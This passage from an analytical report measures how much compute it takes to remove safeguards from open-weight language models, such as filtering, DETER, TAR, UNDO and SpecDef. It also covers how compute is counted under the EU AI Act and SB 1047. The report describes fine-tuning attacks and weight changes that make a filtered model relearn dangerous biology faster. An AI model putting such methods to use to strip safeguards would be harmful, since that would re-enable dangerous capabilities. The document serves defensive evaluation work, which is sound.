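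Someone would also have to re-estimate every year how much compute retraining takes. The catch-up method can do this by finding the model that reaches the same score with the least compute. Errors in the compute estimates can distort the result badly. In early versions of the catch-up analysis, a couple of mistaken entries raised the estimated rate to about 200× a year. If the safeguard withholds knowledge, the comparison also needs a test of that knowledge, because general benchmarks don't measure it.

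## What removing published safeguards costs as a share of pretraining

A drop in the compute needed for retraining matters only if removing a safeguard takes a large share of pretraining compute, and no safeguard in the table below is known to require that much. The highest measured removal share among them is 0.010%. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a language model to be bad at medicine, then undid the effect with one ten-thousandth as many tokens as the model had seen in pretraining. If algorithms improve 3× a year, it would take more than eight years for retraining to need as little compute as removing this safeguard. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* may be stronger, since O'Brien and colleagues report that the attack had still not removed the safeguard when it ended at 0.055%, about an eighteenth of 1%.

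The attack token counts in the table come from the papers, except for TAR, an older method. The pretraining token counts for the 1.03-billion-parameter models are based on the 20 tokens per parameter that Glarou and Jaggi used to train them. RMU is an unlearning method, and token filtering removes individual tokens instead of whole documents.

| Safeguard | Parameters | Attack tokens | Pretraining tokens | Removal share | Source of the share |
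|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 8 billion | Tested to 131 million at most | At least 160 billion | Unknown; tested to 0.08% at most | Arithmetic, with assumed lengths |
| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | More than 305 million | 550 billion | More than 0.055% | Arithmetic |
| Document filtering | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 20.6 billion | 0.0005% | Arithmetic |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.03 billion | 0.15 million | 20.6 billion | 0.0007% | Arithmetic |
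| Token filtering | 1.03 billion | 0.23 million | 20.6 billion | 0.0011% | Arithmetic |
| DETER | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 20.6 billion | 0.010% | The paper |

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in 2024, when most safeguards failed after a few fine-tuning steps. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and trains it against simulated attacks using the two-loop scheme from *Self-Destructing Models*. The outer loop, which changes the original weights, has a second objective that keeps the model's internal activity on harmless text close to what it was before.

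Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the attacked copy means tracing the effect through every step of the attack, which takes a great deal of compute for a large model. TAR approximates this by working out which correction would help at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones.

The outer loop's objective mattered a lot. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a large language model, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then stayed low, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded. When they instead rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible about the next token after an attack, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish.

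"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, against as many as 26 attacks and claimed resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. At the largest settings, an attack could process 64,000 examples, or 131 million tokens if every example were 2,048 tokens long. That is 0.08% of pretraining for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. Developers usually train models of that size on many more tokens, so the true share is probably much lower.

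TAR also did not clearly withstand attacks of that length. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and they cite two evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

Rehearsal also takes a lot of compute if the goal is a high removal share. Each simulated attack that uses 1% of pretraining compute adds that much to the defender's own training, so a hundred such rehearsals use as much compute as the original run. TAR's training involves hundreds of outer steps, each with its own simulated attacks. A defender therefore has to rehearse short attacks and hope that the resistance carries over to long ones. It did in Henderson and colleagues' toy experiment, but TAR's later record is less encouraging.

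### Filtering in *Deep Ignorance*

Filtering avoids the rehearsal problem because the defender doesn't have to anticipate an attack. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then flagged every pretraining document that contained two or more of them. Their stronger filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A more selective version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the model's training compute.

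O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The two did about equally well before any attack. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, and filtering leaves the model without it.

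The 0.055% in the table is where the fine-tuning attack on biology papers stopped. If the safeguard did survive that attack, which a later paper disputes, removing it takes a larger share of pretraining, but this experiment can't show whether that share is 0.06% or 5%. Testing a 1% standard would take an attack of 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times as long as this one.

The 0.055% also applies only to questions that the model has to answer from memory. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence they tested. But an attacker who already has the right passage may not need much help from the model, so it is debatable whether this counts as removing the safeguard.

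### DETER: training against the removed text

A filtered model hasn't learned the forbidden subject, but its training doesn't make it slow to learn that subject later. O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by mixing documents with false biology into the last stage of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge tests. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

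Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a blunter approach. They rank documents from a large collection of educational web pages by medical content and remove the most medical ones until they have cut 20% of the tokens. The most medical quarter of the removed text becomes a suppression set. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on this set, which changes its weights to make its predictions of that text worse. These steps are five times as large as ordinary ones, or three times in the biggest model. The ordinary steps in between maintain the abilities that the developer wants to keep. The suppression steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

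Medicine is a proxy for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn a measurable amount of it, and because biology is close enough to medicine to show whether the suppression also affects related subjects. The attacker fine-tunes the model on biomedical papers from PubMed until it predicts unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that reached this level fastest.

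At 1.03 billion parameters, the attack removed the filtered model's safeguard after 0.10 million tokens and the DETER model's after 2.09 million. This 20-fold improvement is large by the standards of the field. But each attack step covered about 41,000 tokens, so filtering lasted two or three steps and DETER about 51. By the usual formula, pretraining would take 3.7 days on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, and the attack on DETER would take 33 seconds.

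Suppression seems to be harder to remove when it is applied during pretraining. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi ran the same kind of gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining, with a second objective to protect other abilities. The attack then took only 1.06 times as many tokens as it did against filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression during pretraining. Against RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on medical text towards a random direction, the attack took 1.4 times as many tokens at the same model size.

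The side effects were small. The largest DETER model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model and did somewhat worse on biology questions than a model with filtering alone. But a developer can't reach 1% just by suppressing harder. When Glarou and Jaggi increased the size of the suppression steps, resistance grew at first and then levelled off, while the damage to general ability kept growing.

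### Why filtering gets two such different scores

Filtering has a removal share of 0.0005% in one experiment and more than 0.055% in the other, which is over 100 times as high. The main reason is probably that the experiments used different recovery thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the attacked model could answer questions about dangerous biology, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict the next token of a medical paper as well as an unfiltered model could. The models also differ in size, and O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs for about 80 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

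A model can get much better at predicting medical papers without learning much medicine, by picking up the layout of an abstract, stock phrases and common technical terms. Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on medical questions when the models reached the PubMed threshold. The figures below, for models with 521 million parameters, show how much worse each model predicted the correct answers than the unfiltered model did, so zero would mean full recovery.

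| Safeguard | Before the attack | When the attack reached the PubMed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

By the paper's definition, the attack had undone filtering at this point, yet the filtered model was slightly worse at medical questions than before the attack. Some of the remaining gap is unrelated to medicine, because fine-tuning on papers also made the models worse at questions on other subjects. Even so, the attacks do not seem to have restored the models' medical knowledge. All four methods would have higher removal shares if the threshold were based on medical questions.

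It is hard to say how much higher. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest models to 0.08% of pretraining tokens, eight times the share at which the largest DETER model reached the PubMed threshold. The DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered model after the same attack, but by then it was no better protected than a model trained with token filtering. The 20-fold advantage over filtering therefore applies to one measure of recovery.

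The table's comparison between 0.10 million and 2.09 million tokens is much safer than its comparison between the *Deep Ignorance* filter and DETER, because the two models behind those token counts have the same size, training recipe, threshold and search for the best attack. The table does not establish that the filter is five times stronger than DETER.

### Does protection improve as models grow?

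Glarou and Jaggi report that the advantage of suppression grows with model size. They trained models of four sizes, and the shares below are calculated from 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | DETER: attack tokens | DETER: share | Filtering: attack tokens | Filtering: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% | 0.13 million | 0.0058% |
| 224 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% | 0.12 million | 0.0027% |
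| 521 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% | 0.12 million | 0.0012% |
| 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed to undo DETER rises 5.4-fold. The compute needed rises 49-fold because each token also passes through nine times as many parameters. DETER's advantage over filtering grows from 3-fold to 20-fold. Yet its removal share falls from 0.017% to 0.010%, because pretraining compute rises 83-fold over the same range. DETER therefore looks much stronger in larger models if the attacker's budget is fixed, but weaker if durability is measured as a share of pretraining compute.

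A power law makes the condition for a constant share precise. Suppose the compute needed to remove a safeguard from a model with N parameters is

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

where C₀ is the removal cost at some reference size N₀, and k describes how fast the cost grows with size. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. Dividing one by the other gives

removal share = share at N₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^(k − 2)

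The removal share stays constant if k is 2 and falls if k is lower. Any k above zero makes larger models harder to attack on a fixed budget, so when k is between 0 and 2, larger models are harder to attack even though the share falls. For example, if every model needed the same number of attack tokens regardless of size, k would be 1, and each doubling of model size would double the compute needed for the attack and halve the removal share.

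For DETER, a 49-fold increase in removal compute over a 9.1-fold increase in parameters gives k ≈ 1.8. For filtering, k ≈ 0.9. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford (2026) also found that an attacker needed a smaller proportion of pretraining compute for larger models, whether the models were filtered or protected with RMU. The proportion fell faster for RMU.

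These exponents are rough. DETER's k is 1.3, 2.4 and 1.4 between successive model sizes, and a line fitted through all four sizes gives about 1.85. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they used weaker suppression in the largest model, which may have lowered its score. Without that model, k is about 1.9.

Other training choices matter as much as model size. When Glarou and Jaggi began the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, the shares for the three smaller models were nearly constant, at 0.021%, 0.018% and 0.018%. When they pretrained the smallest model with a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns prediction errors into weight changes), undoing DETER took 0.53 million tokens instead of 0.39 million. So it's unclear from these data whether DETER's share falls slowly or holds steady as models grow.

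The exponent for filtering is weak for a different reason, which is that it rests on a difference of less than one step. The average attack took 3.2 steps on the smallest filtered models and 2.4 on the largest. It is safer to say that the number of tokens an attack uses barely changes with model size, which puts k near 1. The share then falls roughly in inverse proportion to model size. This conclusion is fairly secure within the range tested.

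Even on the favourable readings, DETER falls far short of 1%. With k = 2.4, the highest value between any two neighbouring sizes, the share would reach 1% at around 40 trillion parameters. With k = 1.8, the share for a 70-billion-parameter model would be about 0.004%, and removing the safeguard would take about 15 hours on one H100. Both are extrapolations far beyond the data and could easily be wrong. But a method would need either a much better starting point or a much higher exponent to meet a 1% standard at any model size developers now train.

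The share could be even lower for real models, for two reasons. First, developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which lowers the share unless the attack also gets harder. It might, because longer pretraining would include more suppression steps, but nobody has tested this. Second, a real attacker may need only a fixed level of knowledge, whereas the threshold in these experiments rises with model size because the attacker has to match an unfiltered model of the same size. A larger model might start closer to that fixed level, and the compute needed to reach it would then grow more slowly than these exponents suggest.

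It is unclear whether these results carry over from medicine to weapons knowledge. The attackers here had as much medical text as they wanted, whereas someone seeking weapons knowledge might run short of data before they run short of compute.

### Two figures that are easy to mistake for removal shares

Rathi and Radford report that token filtering causes a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine. They measured this before anyone had attacked the model, so it doesn't show how well the filtering resists attack.

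Their method uses a classifier to label each token in the pretraining text as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The stronger version also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder. Labeling individual tokens catches medical phrases in documents mostly about something else and keeps harmless text in documents that are mostly medical. In their experiments, the method removed as much medical ability as document filtering did, with a smaller loss of biology ability.

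To calculate the slowdown, Rathi and Radford measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. To match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need 1/7,000 of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 22 million parameters, more than 80 times smaller than the filtered one.

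An attacker doesn't have to repeat the other 6,999 parts of the training, because the filtered model already handles English, general science and much of biology. Fine-tuning only has to add the medicine. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown before the attack was 7,000-fold for token filtering and about 30-fold for document filtering, a ratio of more than 200. Under attack, token filtering withstood only about nine times as many tokens as document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments at 1.03 billion parameters, the advantage was about twofold.

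The RMU results also suggest that a model's score before an attack is a poor guide to its removal share. Before the attack, Glarou and Jaggi's RMU model with 1.03 billion parameters had a prediction error on PubMed text 4.05 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for filtering alone. But the attacker needed only 50% more tokens to bring the RMU model to the threshold than to bring the filtered model there.

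The other misleading figure is a percentage of training compute used by the defender. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use distillation as a defence. They first apply ordinary unlearning, which makes the model behave as if it lacked the forbidden ability, then train a new, randomly initialised model to imitate its outputs. The new model learns this behaviour without inheriting the ability still hidden in the original.

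To demonstrate the hidden ability, researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost indistinguishable from those of the English-only model. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster. A randomly initialised student that had copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The student and the fine-tuned bilingual model had behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must have been in their weights.

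Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, a version that uses less. UNDO partly damages the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, then repairs it through distillation. More damage makes the model more resistant but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

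That 60% to 80% is the developer's compute. Lee and colleagues tested resistance with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning, and their results don't suggest that an attacker would need a comparable amount. UNDO was meant to match the resistance of a filtered model, which Glarou and Jaggi measured at 0.0005% of pretraining compute for their largest model. UNDO also worked less well on a more realistic model, Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters. It made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered general test scores by almost 5 points on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

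A developer who is already distilling a large model into a smaller one for commercial reasons could add the unlearning step with little extra compute. Otherwise the method takes far more compute than the alternatives. DETER's suppression steps used about 2% of pretraining compute, some 200 times what the successful attack used. A developer can often use more compute than an attacker because it usually has a much larger budget, but the amount it uses is not evidence of how much an attacker will need.

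## Whether a measured removal cost is a true minimum

DETER's removal share of 0.010% comes from the best attack that Glarou and Jaggi tried. Later attacks can only lower that figure, so it is an upper bound on the compute that removal takes. A developer who claims that a safeguard is robust needs a lower bound, meaning an amount of compute below which no attack can succeed:

guaranteed share ≤ true removal share ≤ measured share

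For the safeguards scored so far, nobody has proved a guaranteed share meaningfully above zero.

Measured shares are still reliable for rejecting safeguards. DETER fails a 1% standard, and later attacks can only lower its share. Measured shares are less reliable for safeguards that have withstood every attack so far. The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* has a share of "more than 0.055%" only against the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and a different attack might succeed with a hundredth of the compute. Removal costs in dollars have the same weakness because they are based on the same attacks.

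### How much the choice of attack matters

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a single setting can change the result a lot. They fine-tuned protected models for up to 510 steps and counted the steps needed to score 60% on WMDP's biology questions. They repeated each attack at several learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights.

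| Safeguard | At the lowest rate tested | Steps to reach 60% at the best rate tested |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 31% after 510 steps | 66 |
| RMU | 56% after 510 steps | 23 |
| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | 48% after 510 steps | 126 |
| None (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 60% after 93 steps | 10 |

An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would have reported that all three safeguards held for 510 steps.

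Casper and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but no defence has withstood more than several hundred fine-tuning steps in outside tests. The different units exaggerate the gap, since 300 steps with 16 examples each use 4,800 examples. Still, developers have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for a successful attack once their own attacks have failed.

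Testing every combination of training settings is impractical. Even five options each for the learning rate, training algorithm, dataset and run length give 625 combinations to test on every model.

### What a guarantee would require

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati et al., October 2026) formally defines a guarantee. The definition starts with a single attack, which specifies the weights to train, the training algorithm, the step size and how the attacker samples the data. The recovery time for that attack is the number of updates until the model's average error on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level. If the error never reaches that level, the recovery time is infinite.

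An attacker can choose among many attacks, so the definition then takes a whole family of them and uses the fastest. A certificate is a number, calculated from some property of the released model, that is never larger than this minimum:

certificate ≤ smallest recovery time of any attack in the family

The inequality has to hold for every model that the certificate covers. Adding attacks to the family can only lower the minimum, so a certificate for a narrow family may not hold for a wider one. A certificate of one update adds no information, because any model that hasn't already reached the threshold needs at least one. The definition counts only updates, so to turn a certificate into a removal share, an evaluator would need to know how much compute each update takes and add the compute used for anything the attacker does to the model before training.

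The paper proves that zero mutual information between a model's weights and a set of dangerous documents can't guarantee a recovery time longer than one update. Mutual information is a statistical measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero when a filter removes the documents before training, because the finished weights then reveal nothing about those particular documents. The absence of this information therefore can't certify that an attacker must spend a long time teaching the model the dangerous material.

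Two models can behave identically but learn at different speeds. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by both. An attacker wants it to return the input unchanged, which requires *a* × *b* = 1. A model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 always outputs zero, as does a model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, and this output contains no information about the right answer in either case.

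Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In the first model, raising *a* helps immediately because *b* passes the change on to the output, and one step of the right size fixes the model. In the second, changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so ordinary training changes neither. The second model still isn't secure, because an attacker could make it trainable by editing a weight by hand. Any certificate based only on information gives both models the same number, which must hold for the first model even though it trains faster.

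Large language models have the same freedom on a much larger scale. Many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same outputs, and some are much easier to train than others. Filtering also leaves the model with everything it learned from harmless text. Two people who know no Portuguese may do equally badly on a Portuguese test, but if one speaks Spanish, that person will probably learn enough to pass sooner.

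### The test on the *Deep Ignorance* models

The October paper tests this on the unfiltered and strongly filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. The researchers set aside 100 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and trained each model on the rest once, four questions at a time, for 293 updates. Before some runs, they changed the weights in a way that took little compute, needed no extra training or data, and left the model's behaviour the same. They used this change to make the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly.

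| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 unseen questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the change eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage. The slowed model was trained on all the dangerous biology in the original data, yet in this test it looked better protected than the filtered model. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is missing.

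The unseen questions are a better test of what the models learned, and on those the gap narrowed from about 15 points to about 6. Both numbers are imprecise, because with 100 questions chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 5 points, and the three runs per model differed only in the order of the training questions.

At one point the paper calls the original *Deep Ignorance* results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were stored. Elsewhere it limits its conclusion to these runs and this budget, and the evidence supports that narrower claim much better. The researchers never applied the same speed-up to the unfiltered model. If that model also learns faster after the change, filtering may still delay learning when both models are in their fastest form.

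The experiments also used only one simple training algorithm at one learning rate. Rosati and colleagues' earlier results suggest that a higher rate might have sped up training of the unchanged filtered model too. The paper's exact result about how changing the model this way affects training doesn't cover algorithms that adjust the step size separately for each weight, which many attackers use. The training runs were also tiny compared with the original attack, which used 305 million tokens. Repeating that attack on the changed model would show whether filtering still provides long resistance after the change, and the models needed to do this are public.

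The effect was larger in a second experiment. The researchers used unlearning to make a very small language model forget how to recognise two categories of news story, then measured how many updates it needed to relearn them. A change of the same kind cut that number from 280 to 25. However, the comparison comes from a single run, and both versions learned fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tested, so a still higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

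The *Deep Ignorance* test also shows how far a removal share can fall when the attack and the threshold change together. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. After training on 1,172 questions, the changed filtered model scored 54% on questions it hadn't seen. At an assumed 150 tokens per question, this training used about 176,000 tokens, or 0.00003% of pretraining. An evaluator who set the recovery threshold at 50% would have to report this share, which is less than a thousandth of 0.055%. This share probably understates the filter's value, because a model trained on exam questions can learn how the questions are written without learning much biology.

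According to the paper, filtering can still be useful, but the absence of information does not prove that an attack will be slow.

### Proofs for a narrow family of attacks

A developer could try to prove a lower bound that covers only some kinds of attack. Rosati and colleagues did this with a defence called SpecDef, which leaves a model's answers the same but makes the model hard to train. Under standard mathematical assumptions, they prove that SpecDef can slow ordinary training by as much as the defender likes. In their experiments, strong enough versions made models break down before they relearned anything, even when the attacker used more advanced training algorithms.

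The SpecDef paper also proves that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, this took roughly 4 to 10 times as many parameters, depending on the defence's strength. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Without SpecDef, training removed the model's refusals within 10 steps. If an attack needs only a few steps, making each one take nearly three times as long adds very little to the removal share.

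SpecDef's guarantee holds for the attacks it covers, but an attacker can switch to one it doesn't cover with little compute. SpecDef also slows training on every subject, so it obstructs harmless fine-tuning, which is a main reason to publish weights. Rosati and colleagues think its practical use is preventing people from removing safeguards by accident.

### Relying on the best known attack

Security engineers rarely have proven lower bounds on the cost of an attack either. Nobody has proved that AES, the standard cipher for protecting data, is hard to break. People trust it because cryptographers have attacked it for more than two decades and their best methods are barely faster than trying every key. A regulator that required proof would have to reject AES as well as every safeguard discussed here.

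The comparison with AES supports using measured costs, but it doesn't make the measured costs for safeguards as credible as those for AES. Far fewer people have attacked any one model's safeguards, and for much less time. AES also has a much larger margin, since an attack on it could become a million times faster and still be too slow to be practical. If an attack on DETER became only ten times faster, DETER's removal share would fall to 0.001%.

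Burglary ratings for safes are a closer match. A testing laboratory gives its staff a specified set of tools and certifies that they failed to open the safe within, say, 30 minutes of work. The buyer learns how long the safe held and against which tools, and nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe can't be opened. A removal share could carry the same information. For DETER it would look like this:

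| What to disclose | DETER, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Measured share | 0.010%, or 2.09 million tokens |
| Recovery threshold | The unfiltered model's prediction error on unseen PubMed text |
| Attack family | Fine-tuning on PubMed papers |
| Search effort | Learning rate and schedule tuned separately for each model |
| Compute used in the search | Not included in the share |
| Repetition | Three fine-tuning runs on a model pretrained once |
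| Attackers | The researchers who designed the defence |
| Safety margin | None |

Glarou and Jaggi disclose most of this, and say that they did not test modifications of the model exhaustively. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives reason to also report the form of the weights at the start of the attack and which weights the attacker trained. The entry for the attack family also matters because *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that some safeguards fail against methods that need no training, which the share of pretraining compute doesn't cover.

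A safety margin would allow for attacks that nobody has found yet. Suppose a developer wants to be fairly confident that removal takes at least 1% of pretraining compute, and thinks a better attack could need only a tenth as much compute as the best known ones. The safeguard should then withstand known attacks that use up to 10% of pretraining compute. The factor of ten is a guess, but it doesn't seem excessive, since one change that took little compute made relearning 11 times faster in the unlearning experiment. A model with public weights needs a larger margin than a closed model, because nobody can recall the weights when attacks improve.

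The search needn't be expensive for small models. If the developer of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model gave an independent team 1% of the model's pretraining compute to try to break the safeguard, that compute would cost about $400 at the prices used earlier. For the invented model with 70 billion parameters, it would cost about $78,000. If the team failed, the developer could report that skilled attackers had used 1% of pretraining compute across all their runs without removing the safeguard.

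## How a rule would count the original training compute

Two evaluators who agree on the best attack against a model can still report different removal shares if they count its training compute differently. One might count only the pretraining run, while the other adds the compute used for later training, for generating data or for training a larger model from which this one was distilled. A standard would have to define what to count. Most of the numbers would also have to come from the developer, who benefits from a smaller total because it raises the safeguard's score.

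Lawmakers have already written rules that use a share of original training compute to determine who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. These rules don't test safeguards, but their drafters ran into many of the same counting problems.

### Who answers for a modified model

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model (usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market) has to document it. Providers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. The Act doesn't say when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold, under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.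 The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

For the invented model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion pretraining tokens, a third of pretraining compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. The attack that undid DETER used 0.010% of pretraining compute, and a third is about 3,300 times that share. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards and publish the result while staying far below the threshold. The Commission's criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses compute as a sign of such a change. That may work for capabilities, but removing a safeguard can change the risk with almost no compute.

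The Commission uses a share because people who modify large models would reach a fixed amount of compute sooner than people who modify small ones. This is a good argument for treating companies equally, but it is unrelated to how much protection the public gets. The rule may have changed little since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports no change to the one-third threshold, though it mentions 2026 guidelines on general-purpose models and gives two conflicting dates for them.

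California came close to adopting a percentage in 2024. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have made developers answerable for modified versions of their models. An amendment ended that responsibility once someone had fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of its original training compute. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, because developers of open models could otherwise have been liable for unrelated models that other people trained on top of theirs. To make the percentage workable, the bill would also have required developers who let others fine-tune a model to give them enough information to tell whether they had passed 25%.

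In June 2024, the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed replacing the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 30% of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the smallest the bill covered, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), gives no explicit reason for the change, but questions whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third of its original compute: "It is not clear that this is possible." The committee cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about 0.0000015% of 13 trillion. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily the loss of a safeguard, but the committee had noticed the large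 gap between fine-tuning and original training that experiments on safeguards later measured.

Amendments to SB 1047 in August added a condition in dollars. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says the original developer stayed responsible unless the person fine-tuning the model used more than $10 million of compute and also exceeded the threshold number of operations. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, says the $10 million figure was meant to protect open-source developers. It also mentions that people may not know how much fine-tuning an open model had before its release. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

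The drafters probably abandoned the percentage because people who fine-tune a model can check a fixed amount of compute or money against their own bills, without knowing what the original developer used. This is an inference, since Calvin explains the dollar figure but not the earlier switch away from a percentage.

Anthropic's 1% allowance for extra work by evaluators dates from the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps that structure. Another number in the early policy, a "6x scaling buffer", is a useful warning because it was harder to test against than to write down. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques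 couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

### What belongs in the total

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting. Developers should count everything they use on the way to the final system, except open resources they got for free and work that only reduces risks to society. They may estimate when they can't get exact figures, but should produce an itemised report that an auditor can check. Regulators should set separate thresholds for money and compute, and update them often.

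These principles are for laws that apply above a certain amount of compute, where developers also gain from a small total. They disagree with the Commission's rules on several items that would change a removal share:

| Compute used for | European Commission | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data | Counts, even for samples the developer discards | Counts |
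| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Counts, though basic research is a grey area |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Training another developer's open base model | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Counts | Doesn't count |

The Commission's column describes models with systemic risk. For other models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights.

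Ordinary measurement error matters much less than these choices. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a safeguard with a reported share of 1% could have a true share of about 0.8% to 1.4%. Recomputation makes a similar difference, since O'Brien and colleagues' training run used 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of the formula's 6. A developer could raise a share from 1% to 1.39% by taking the attack's compute from chip records and the original training's compute from the formula. Using the same method for both prevents this.

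The larger disagreements depend on what a share is for. If it is meant to reflect the compute a release saves attackers, the total should cover the work an attacker would have to repeat to get an equivalent model, which supports leaving out work on safeguards. If a developer with a 1% share used extra compute equal to 60% of pretraining to build the safeguard, counting that compute would lower the share to about 0.6% and penalise the developer for the extra work. Developers could abuse the exemption by labelling ordinary training as safety work, so Casper, Bailey and Schreier want them to justify each exemption in a form others can audit.

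### Reinforcement learning, experiments and synthetic data

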